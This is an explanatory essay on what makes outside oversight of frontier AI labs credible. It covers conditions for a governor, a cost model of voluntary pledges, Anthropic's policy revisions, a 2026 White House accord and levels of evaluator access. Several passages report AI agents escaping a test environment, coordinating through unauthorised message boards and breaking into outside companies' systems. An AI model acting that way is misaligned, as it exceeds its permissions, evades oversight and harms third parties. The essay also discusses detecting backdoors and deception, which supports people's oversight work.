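# What makes an external governor of AI labs credible

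## What an external governor is and which conditions it must meet

An external governor is a person, body or arrangement outside an AI lab that is meant to limit what the lab builds, uses or releases. "Lab" is short for frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An external governor can be a public regulator, a team of outside testers or a binding agreement among competitors. The lab being limited is the governed party. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the heads of several labs began asking for outside restraint, and proposals for external governors multiplied. The proposals differ widely in whether they would make a lab do anything it would not otherwise do.

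### From the steam engine to the lab

The word "governor" comes from engineering. In 1788 James Watt adapted for his steam engine a device that millers already used in windmills. Two weighted balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage narrows the valve that admits steam. When it slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again. The turning shaft drives the device, and the linkage controls the steam directly, so nobody has to report the engine's speed or consent to the correction.

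People who write about AI have used much the same image. Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind, in a comment reprinted by Deseret News (2026), recalled the rods that governed the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and asked for "control rods for the intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own development. Keep the Future Human uses the word "governor" almost literally. It proposes that any cluster of AI chips capable of more than 10^18 operations per second should need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor would receive data from the hardware along with each request for more computation.

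Unlike an engine, though, a lab can do a great deal to influence its governor. It can argue, usually with better knowledge of its own models than the governor has. It can hire the governor's staff. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, observes that the people able to do such work have often worked for a lab, or will. A lab can also lobby. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require. Finally, a lab can rewrite rules, at least those it wrote itself. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its safety policy in February 2026.

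A second mismatch is that labs have no agreed target number comparable to the speed a mill owner wanted. Whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement that a governor can get wrong, just as a lab can.

### Why labs' own oversight draws doubt

Labs already test their models, review them internally and publish safety policies. The best argument for leaving oversight to them is practical, because they may be the first able to measure some catastrophic failures. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that possibility and calls a world without the labs' testing irresponsible, but it distinguishes a first line of defence from the final say. The paper is about businesses that use AI, and it would give those businesses the final say over their actions. The distinction is just as useful for a lab's decision to train or release a model.

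*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that some activities can be turned on oneself, as when a car drives itself, but judging cannot. On this view, a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing at all, rather than refereeing badly, and drivers who issue their own licences have no licences. This is partly a point about words, since a lab's internal checks can catch a dangerous model whatever they are called. Sawaf accepts that these checks bring measurable improvement against the more contained harms.

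The argument from incentives seems stronger. *AI's safety reckoning* (Financial Express, 2026) argues that the labs cannot be "racers, rule-makers, and referees" at once, because their valuations and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment depend on staying ahead. Sawaf provides some evidence for this, recounting that no AI company paused when a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

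In 2026 people inside the labs began to say something similar. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The statement, reprinted in full in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow its pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps, of which a lab can take only the first by itself.

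Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names the standard model of this situation, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each choose to race or to slow down. Each lab's first choice is to race while the other slows, its second is for both to slow, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow while the other races. Racing is then better for each lab whatever the other does, so both race and get their third choice. An outside body can get them their second choice by binding both to slow down.

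The model depends on that ranking, but the labs may not be so stuck. They control their own research schedules and release dates. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies in July. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). "No lab can slow down alone" is therefore too strong if taken literally. Rosenbacke and colleagues say more accurately that each company can slow itself but not the others.

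Gabriela Ramos suspects that the labs' proposals may be an attempt to head off government regulation, and in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* she asks who would select the supposedly independent evaluators. The labs' motive does not much affect the case for an external governor, because lab leaders who are sincere need somebody outside to bind their rivals, and the public needs somebody outside to bind any who are not.

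### The four conditions

Being outside the labs is not enough to make a governor credible. Sawaf points out that regulators, too, mostly reach AI systems through the labs' own reporting and cooperation. The other conditions can be grouped under four headings: visibility, speed, contestability and resistance to switching. The first two carry over from the engine governor. The other two are needed because a lab, unlike an engine, disputes judgements and can act on its governor. This grouping is one way of organising the question, not an established theory.

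**Visibility** is the governor's ability to learn what the lab is doing without relying on the lab's own account. The American aviation regulator lacked it with the Boeing 737 MAX because it let Boeing do much of the checking, and two crashes killed 346 people. Access that a lab grants as a favour gives only weak visibility. The policy writer Leicht describes outside evaluators whom a developer invited in after an incident. They had six days to investigate, and then had to explain to others what the developer had not allowed them to do.

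**Speed** is the ability to detect, decide and act before harm is done or becomes irreversible. A yearly car inspection has little of it. The inspector is independent and examines the actual brakes, but if they fail a month after the test, they could cause an accident at any time in the eleven months before the next one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-like creature who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A slow governor can still be fast enough if the activity it checks must wait for its decision. Quarantining ships for forty days worked because they had to stay outside the harbour until it was over.

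**Contestability** is the practical ability to challenge a decision or finding with evidence and get an answer that can change it. Outsiders should be able to challenge the lab, and the lab should be able to challenge a mistaken governor. Contestability commonly fails the way it did in a cockpit at Tenerife in 1977, before the deadliest accident in aviation history. A junior officer doubted the captain's decision but did not insist, and the captain did not listen. Airlines have since required captains to answer a co-pilot's doubts.

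Visibility and contestability both involve disclosure, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which deals with governments' own use of AI, distinguishes between them. A state may know which AI systems it runs and who is responsible for them, while a person harmed by one of those systems has no way to learn of it, object and get the decision corrected. The paper calls this "visibility-first governance". *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* applies a similar standard to AI companies. It considers a system of governance contestable only if it both permits public challenge and responds to it, so a comment box alone would not be enough.

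**Resistance to switching** means the lab cannot switch the governor off, swap it for a milder one, or rewrite its rules. Enron, the American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen millions of dollars. Andersen signed the accounts, and both firms collapsed. The audit failed even though nobody had abolished it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

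The conditions can conflict, which is one reason a governor that looks strong on paper may disappoint. Hearing a challenge properly takes time, which slows the governor down. An overseer who works inside the lab sees more but also depends more on the lab's goodwill, and may be captured, meaning that they come to serve the lab's interests. Making a governor hard to remove helps only if it governs well, so the harder it is to remove, the more its decisions need to be open to challenge.

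### Whether the power to stop is a fifth condition

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the closest published comparison. They define control as existing when someone can detect that something is seriously wrong, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and undo what it did, and stands to lose something by failing to act. A fuller definition in the same paper adds that the intervention must come while it can still change the outcome. If nobody can reverse a decision, control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

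Much of this definition matches the four conditions. Detecting a problem requires visibility, and challenging a decision requires contestability. Reversal is related to speed, because a governor has more time to act when the lab can still undo what it did. The definition leaves out resistance to switching, probably because it also covers people inside a lab. The paper discusses that condition separately, under who appoints, pays and dismisses the supervisor.

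That leaves two elements without a counterpart. One is having something to lose. The four conditions describe only what a governor is able to do, so a governor could meet them all and still fail to act. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

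The other is stop authority, the power to halt or delay training, internal use or release, as distinct from the power to warn. Without its linkage to the valve, Watt's steam engine governor would still register the engine's speed but could not control it, which suggests that stop authority belongs among the conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that most labs' outside checks have the same limitation, since the evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Amodei himself has argued that government should be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June.

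However, bodies that lack the power to block a decision sometimes still influence it. In Sweden, a council of senior judges publishes an opinion on whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes. The council cannot block the bill, but a government that ignores its objections has to do so publicly. An evaluator's report could work in a similar way if customers, insurers or courts acted on it. The body that investigates a lab can also be separate from the one with the power to stop it, just as police gather evidence and judges pass sentence.

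Stop authority should probably be required of the arrangement as a whole, not of every body within it. Some body has to hold it, and whoever watches the lab needs a dependable way to reach that body. Stop authority is the power itself, while the four conditions determine whether anyone can use it well. For example, an undisputed right to halt a training run is of little use to a regulator that hears about the run afterwards.

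### Telling constraint from reassurance

One test of an external governor is whether anyone can name a decision that the lab made differently, or would make differently, because the governor exists. If nobody can, the governor may be reassuring the public without constraining the lab. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* warns that industry self-regulation can do harm this way, by giving a false appearance of accountability that weakens political support for binding rules. Fathom promotes private verification of labs, so it has a stake in alternatives to self-regulation, but the mechanism is plausible.

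In September 2026 there were few results. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that no company backing Amodei's proposal had publicly identified a model it would delay. The same article reports that Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. That pause and OpenAI's in July were real changes of conduct, but each lab chose to pause after its own incidents, so the pauses are evidence of self-restraint and provide little evidence about any external governor.

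The test can miss a good governor's influence, because a lab may mostly drop risky plans in anticipation of the governor's objections, before anyone outside hears of them. It can also count staged concessions, in which a lab gives up something it never meant to do. One partial remedy is for the lab to record its intended decision before the governor's review, so that outsiders can compare it with the final decision.

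Rosenbacke and colleagues set a more detailed bar for any organisation that says somebody can stop it. Its answer must contain four things:

- A name: an identifiable person who owns the decision and can be asked about it afterwards.
- A date on which the arrangement took effect, or will.
- A number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- A stop that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

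They do not treat the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops may mean either that supervision is vigilant or that earlier checks failed. They find the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed a stop, most telling. This fits their account of banking, where supervisors use the mild powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest. They expect labs to game the numbers as soon as the numbers matter. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose.

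Even so, the bar separates statements that otherwise sound alike. "We work closely with leading independent experts" contains none of the four required elements. Suppose a lab wrote instead that its head of deployment had postponed a release by six weeks in March after an outside evaluator objected, that this was one of five decisions changed that year out of twenty challenged, and that observers had watched a test of the stop in June. An outsider with access could check whether each of these claims was true.

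## Why a pledge that nobody can check does not bind a lab

A pledge is a lab's public promise that no law or contract enforces. Labs have made many since 2023, and after AI models broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the American government responded by getting another. A lab may well keep a pledge because its leaders believe in it, but outsiders cannot observe belief, and leaders can leave. It therefore helps to ask when a lab would keep a pledge out of self-interest alone.

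### When keeping a pledge pays

Let g be what the lab gains by breaking the pledge, p the chance that somebody catches it, and s what it loses if that happens. A breach then costs the lab p × s on average, so a purely self-interested lab keeps its word only if

p × s ≥ g

Suppose a lab would earn an extra $100 million by skipping a promised round of tests (g = 100). If exposure would cost it $300 million in lost customers and departing staff, the lab keeps the pledge as long as p, the probability of detection, is at least 100/300, or one third. If exposure would cost only $50 million, the lab breaks the pledge even when detection is certain, because it gains $100 million and loses $50 million.

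When nobody can check a pledge, the chance of detecting a breach is close to zero. If that chance is 1%, a lab that gains 100 by breaking its pledge would have to lose 10,000 when exposed to be deterred, and embarrassment rarely does that much damage. The chance is seldom exactly zero, because employees talk to journalists, but leaks can come too late. In September 2026, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). By then, the leak could not prevent the hacking.

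The gain from a breach also changes over time. A lab with a comfortable lead loses little by waiting for tests, but a lab three weeks ahead of its nearest rival may lose first place. If the gain g rises from 100 to 400 while the penalty s stays at 300, the lab still gains from a breach even if it is certain to be caught. A pledge can therefore hold for years while it is easy to keep, then fail the first time keeping it would mean giving up something significant. This problem especially affects pledges to slow down.

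This simplified model treats a lab as a single calculating actor and leaves out conscience and carelessness. Nobody can measure g or s precisely. The model is mainly useful for finding what is missing when a pledge looks weak.

### Four defects

A pledge can fail because outsiders cannot observe a breach. Most lab promises concern what happens inside the company, such as who can copy a model or which tests staff ran before using it. Sometimes outsiders cannot even read the terms. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still asked President Trump to publish the framework.

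If a pledge is worded vaguely, people may see exactly what a lab did and still disagree about whether it broke the pledge. In the inequality, p is the chance that somebody sees the conduct multiplied by the chance that those who see it agree it was a breach. If the first is 80% and the second is 25%, p is 20%. With s at 300, the expected loss from a breach is 60, which is less than the gain of 100.

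A breach may also have little effect on the lab, even when everyone can see it and agrees on what it was. This is the case where s is 50, and better inspection does not help.

A lab may also be able to rewrite its pledge before acting against it, and so never commit a breach. Let g be the lab's gain from escaping the pledge, p the chance that a breach is detected, s the harm to the lab if it is, and e the harm from rewriting the pledge openly, including bad headlines and lost trust. A self-interested lab will take whichever route harms it less, so the pledge holds only if e and p × s are both at least as large as g. Suppose detection is certain, g is 100, s is 300 and e is 60. The lab rewrites the pledge and comes out 40 ahead. Better inspection alone may therefore just lead labs to revise their promises instead of breaking them.

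A lab needs some freedom to revise its pledge, since a safety test that made sense in 2023 may be useless in 2026. But it is a problem if the lab alone decides what to change and can do so just as the pledge starts to matter.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included outside testing, public reporting and securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies complied.

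In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check compliance from outside the companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

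The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of that gap may exist because some commitments were a poor fit for companies that mostly do not build models.

The 53% figure measures how much of the pledge an outsider could confirm after reviewing hundreds of documents. It does not show that the companies broke almost half of their promises, because a zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. A company might have guarded its weights carefully and published nothing about it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments.

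Companies scored lowest on model weight security, with an average of 17% and eleven of the sixteen at zero. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit 17%.) Failures on this commitment could be among the most damaging, because a thief who copies the weights has the model.

The study's two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguous wording. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", with no indication of what would count. High scores can also mislead. The commitment on watermarking, which means marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, averaged 92%, but half of the companies had nothing to mark because they made no models that generate sound or images.

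The scores do not show whether signing changed any company's behavior. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but they might have done so anyway because it helps advertise the models.

### How labs rewrote their promises to pause

The best-documented case of a lab changing its own promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to applying a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready in time.

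Anthropic publishes a dated list of the policy's versions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the old wording with the new, including a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards in some circumstances. Together they give this history:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Introduced safeguards tied to capability levels and an implied duty to pause. The escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency". |
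| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Widened the escape clause to cover a rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop. |
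| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Removed the implied duty to pause. Separated Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause. |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's own governance, request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. |
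| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. |

Some of these edits, such as those in version 3.2, strengthened the policy. Others made a requirement easier to meet around the time it began to apply. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and the new version of the policy doubled the permitted interval between evaluations. Anthropic's explanation that rushed tests are worse is reasonable, and outsiders know about the lapse only because the company disclosed it, but the company still set its own new deadline after missing the old one.

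Version 3.0 was the largest change, and Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for it. The company often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had acted slowly. One company alone might also be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

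Anthropic's central argument was that a lab that pauses while others continue hands the lead to less careful developers and loses its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In the terms of the inequality, Anthropic was saying that g had grown too large. Williams and Freund relay another reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Pledges generally have this weakness when the promiser also judges whether the condition has been met.

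Critics of Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy mostly objected that the company had broken an expectation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes outsiders who concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much any more. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded that readers could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post answered that if the promise had always depended on other labs, Anthropic could have stated that directly in the policy.

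The escape clause was there from the start, but in a footnote, and the headline promise sounded firmer than it was. Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not follow. They also expect the change to make deployment of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. When outsiders judge a pledge, the terms on which the lab can change it deserve at least as much attention as the promise itself.

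In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. Some of these goals are more precise than the old commitments. One was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its weapons safeguards as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic met this goal on October 6, 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The page keeps the goal's original wording, so readers can compare it with any later version. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. These records make it harder for Anthropic to change its commitments unnoticed. But Anthropic still sets the goals and grades the results, and version 3.0 of the policy required independent review of a Risk Report only in narrow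 circumstances.

Other labs have moved in the same direction. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Its seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public material and a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

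The grades are judgements by a panel that includes several prominent people worried about advanced AI, and Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. The finding about pause commitments depends less on the panel's views, because anyone can compare an old policy with a new one. It suggests that other labs also faced the pressure Anthropic described.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

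On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that four chief executives signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

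The accord describes four layers of controls and audits that each company should put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
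4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says it creates no legal duty or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the companies need not publish their audit results. According to Business Standard, the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can apparently choose its own auditor.

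CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, is required by law to make its agreements with companies effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A writer who negotiated such agreements applies these standards to an AI safety pact in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The pact's key sentence begins "we believe each company should implement". The writer says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show such a statement to be false.

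That criticism is fair to the sentence but slightly harsh on the whole document. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as also writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Parts of this commitment are easy to check, because a journalist can ask a lab which auditor it has hired and who sits on the board committee, and would learn something even from a refusal to answer.

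The accord's substance is much harder to check. The accord does not define terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls", as the AI governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky notes in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the lab decides what they are intended to do, so a lab with modest controls that work as designed could pass. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which gives them joint control over what the accord will come to mean. Wheeler (2026) similarly complains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

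The accord has all four defects, and none of its layers gives anyone outside a lab the power to stop anything. Its most promising element is the external auditor. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Nautilus recounts that earlier in September he had called for a stronger measure, embedded evaluators who work inside a lab, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had committed to them.

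### What pledges are good for

Companies can make a pledge quickly. The first seven signed the White House's pledge in July 2023, only months after GPT-4 came out. More than two years later, Anthropic still saw little momentum for safety at the federal level. A pledge can also cover risks that lawmakers do not yet understand well enough to regulate. National Law Review adds that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, while the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls would not.

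Pledges also spread norms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so since 2023. The safety commitments that companies made at a government summit in Seoul in 2024 also contributed. Inside a lab, a pledge can help staff who want to take safety seriously. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which is a real change in conduct, though a self-reported one.

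A lab that breaks a public pledge can also be embarrassed. A written promise lets employees and journalists compare what a lab said with what it does, which raises s a little. Sixteen companies could be scored against their commitments only because they had made some. But a pledge can also have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

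The best argument for pledges is probably that they can become law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform these requirements. The accord also leaves room for later laws. Legislation matters because labs can abandon a pledge or never sign it, and, as Just Security argued about the June executive order, a voluntary regime cannot bind an unwilling developer.

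In the meantime, labs could write better pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend precise goals, a statement of what evidence would show that a company has met them, and a public report after, say, six months. Applied to the accord's third layer, the promise might read: "By March 31, 2027 we will hire an auditor from a list kept by a public body. The auditor will publish its findings within 30 days of finishing. We will give a year's notice before changing these terms." Publication raises p, as does the precise wording, because a missed date is hard to dispute. The notice period, if the lab honours it, makes a convenient last-minute edit much harder.

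None of this does much to deter a lab that would lose little by breaking its pledge. The lab could deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit the money if caught in a breach. If the gain from a breach, g, were 100 and an outsider had a one-in-three chance of catching it, the deposit would need to be about 300, less the value of the reputation the lab would also lose. Such an agreement would be a contract rather than a pledge.

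## What a governor must be able to see

Outsiders' chances of catching a lab that breaks its word depend on which parts of its work they can observe. Labs do much of their work on a model before the public hears of it, and some models never leave the company.

### A model's life from the outside

A lab starts with training data and training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Outsiders get at most an outline of the data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published evaluation reports. It found that no lab appeared to have told evaluators much more than which topics it had included or excluded and which subjects its safety training covered. This information would not reveal how much text about dangerous pathogens had got past the lab's filters.

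Outsiders can also miss bad behaviour that develops during training. OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards in training in May 2026, two months before they used one to coordinate a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incident.

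During training, the lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and it later makes variants for its own researchers or for particular customers. Most outside evaluators have only the access that ordinary users have, while a few see a version shortly before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the flagship model is well controlled but never looks at a riskier variant.

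The lab may also use a model inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal models often run with fewer safeguards and more powers, such as permission to change the company's code or start training runs. Customers and journalists can't use these models, so outsiders normally learn only what the lab volunteers. METR has had more access than most outsiders. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence, though the companies approved which of that evidence it could use.

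Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, software that monitors a model's reasoning, and rules about which employees may use the model. Outsiders may get a list of these safeguards, but a list does not show how many dangerous requests get through or whether someone has recently loosened a filter. Testers at British and American government institutes have seen more, because OpenAI and Anthropic have given them several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses.

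Outsiders usually hear about incidents from the lab itself. Holz complains in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the labs could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened when research models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. That claim is slightly too strong, since The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. But a victim sees only the damage to its own systems, and a near miss inside a lab has no outside victim to report it.

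When a lab releases a model, it often publishes a "system card", a report that includes test results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that labs sometimes give little detail about how they got those results. Labs normally don't share the meeting notes and decision logs that would show whether anyone objected to the release and who overruled them.

### Levels of access

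Charnock and colleagues separate three things that a lab can grant an evaluator: use of the model, information about it, and time.

Black-box access is limited to queries, so evaluators send the model requests and read its answers. A generous version also lets them turn off the filters and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They may also get a "helpful-only" variant, which the lab has not trained to refuse harmful requests and which helps them tell whether the model is unable to do something dangerous or just refuses to.

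Queries are a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Grey-box access, a partial view of the model's workings, can include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator who knows which answer to look for can multiply the probabilities of its words to calculate the one-in-10,000 figure directly. Grey-box access can also let evaluators train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden.

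White-box access adds the model's full internals, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Evaluators can search these for signs of deception that do not appear in the model's words, or alter them and watch how its behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this on a lab's closed models.

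A governor can learn things from documents that it cannot learn by testing the model, such as what the lab's own tests found. The least a lab can provide is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the other extreme, the lab hands over complete internal test reports and its rules on employees' access. Brundage and colleagues would add interviews with staff, who can say whether people follow the written procedures.

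Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to checkpoints and helpful-only variants | Outline of training data, list of safeguards and how well the filters work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
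| AL2 | Word probabilities and further training on evaluators' data | Tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the results |

More of one element does not make up for too little of another. Even an evaluator who has read every document will find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a secret trigger that changes a model's behaviour) through queries. An evaluator with only four days cannot make much use of a thousand pages of documents.

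The levels are partly an interpretation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But in 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their access was too short to qualify even as AL1. Charnock and colleagues think labs could already offer AL2 without serious security risks.

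### Levels of assurance

While an access level describes what evaluators can see, a level of assurance describes how far everyone else can rely on their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditors must take on trust.

Suppose a lab assures the public that it has trained no model larger than the one it released. This matters because, if it is true, tests of the released model probably cover the most powerful system the lab has. What auditors could conclude depends on the level:

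- At AAL-1, a small team tests the released model for a few weeks, mostly through queries. It could report that it found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability in that model. On whether a larger model exists, it has only the lab's word.
- At AAL-2, auditors spend months at the task, interview staff from several departments and examine records of how the lab used its computing power. They would probably catch a careless misstatement, but they could miss a training run that the lab deliberately kept out of the records they saw.
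- At AAL-3, auditors monitor the lab for years and account for all its computing. Say the released model took 40 units of computing to train, the lab's chips could have supplied 100 in the period, and the logs trace 95 of those to known work. The missing 5 are too few to train a second model of that size, so the auditors can support the claim.
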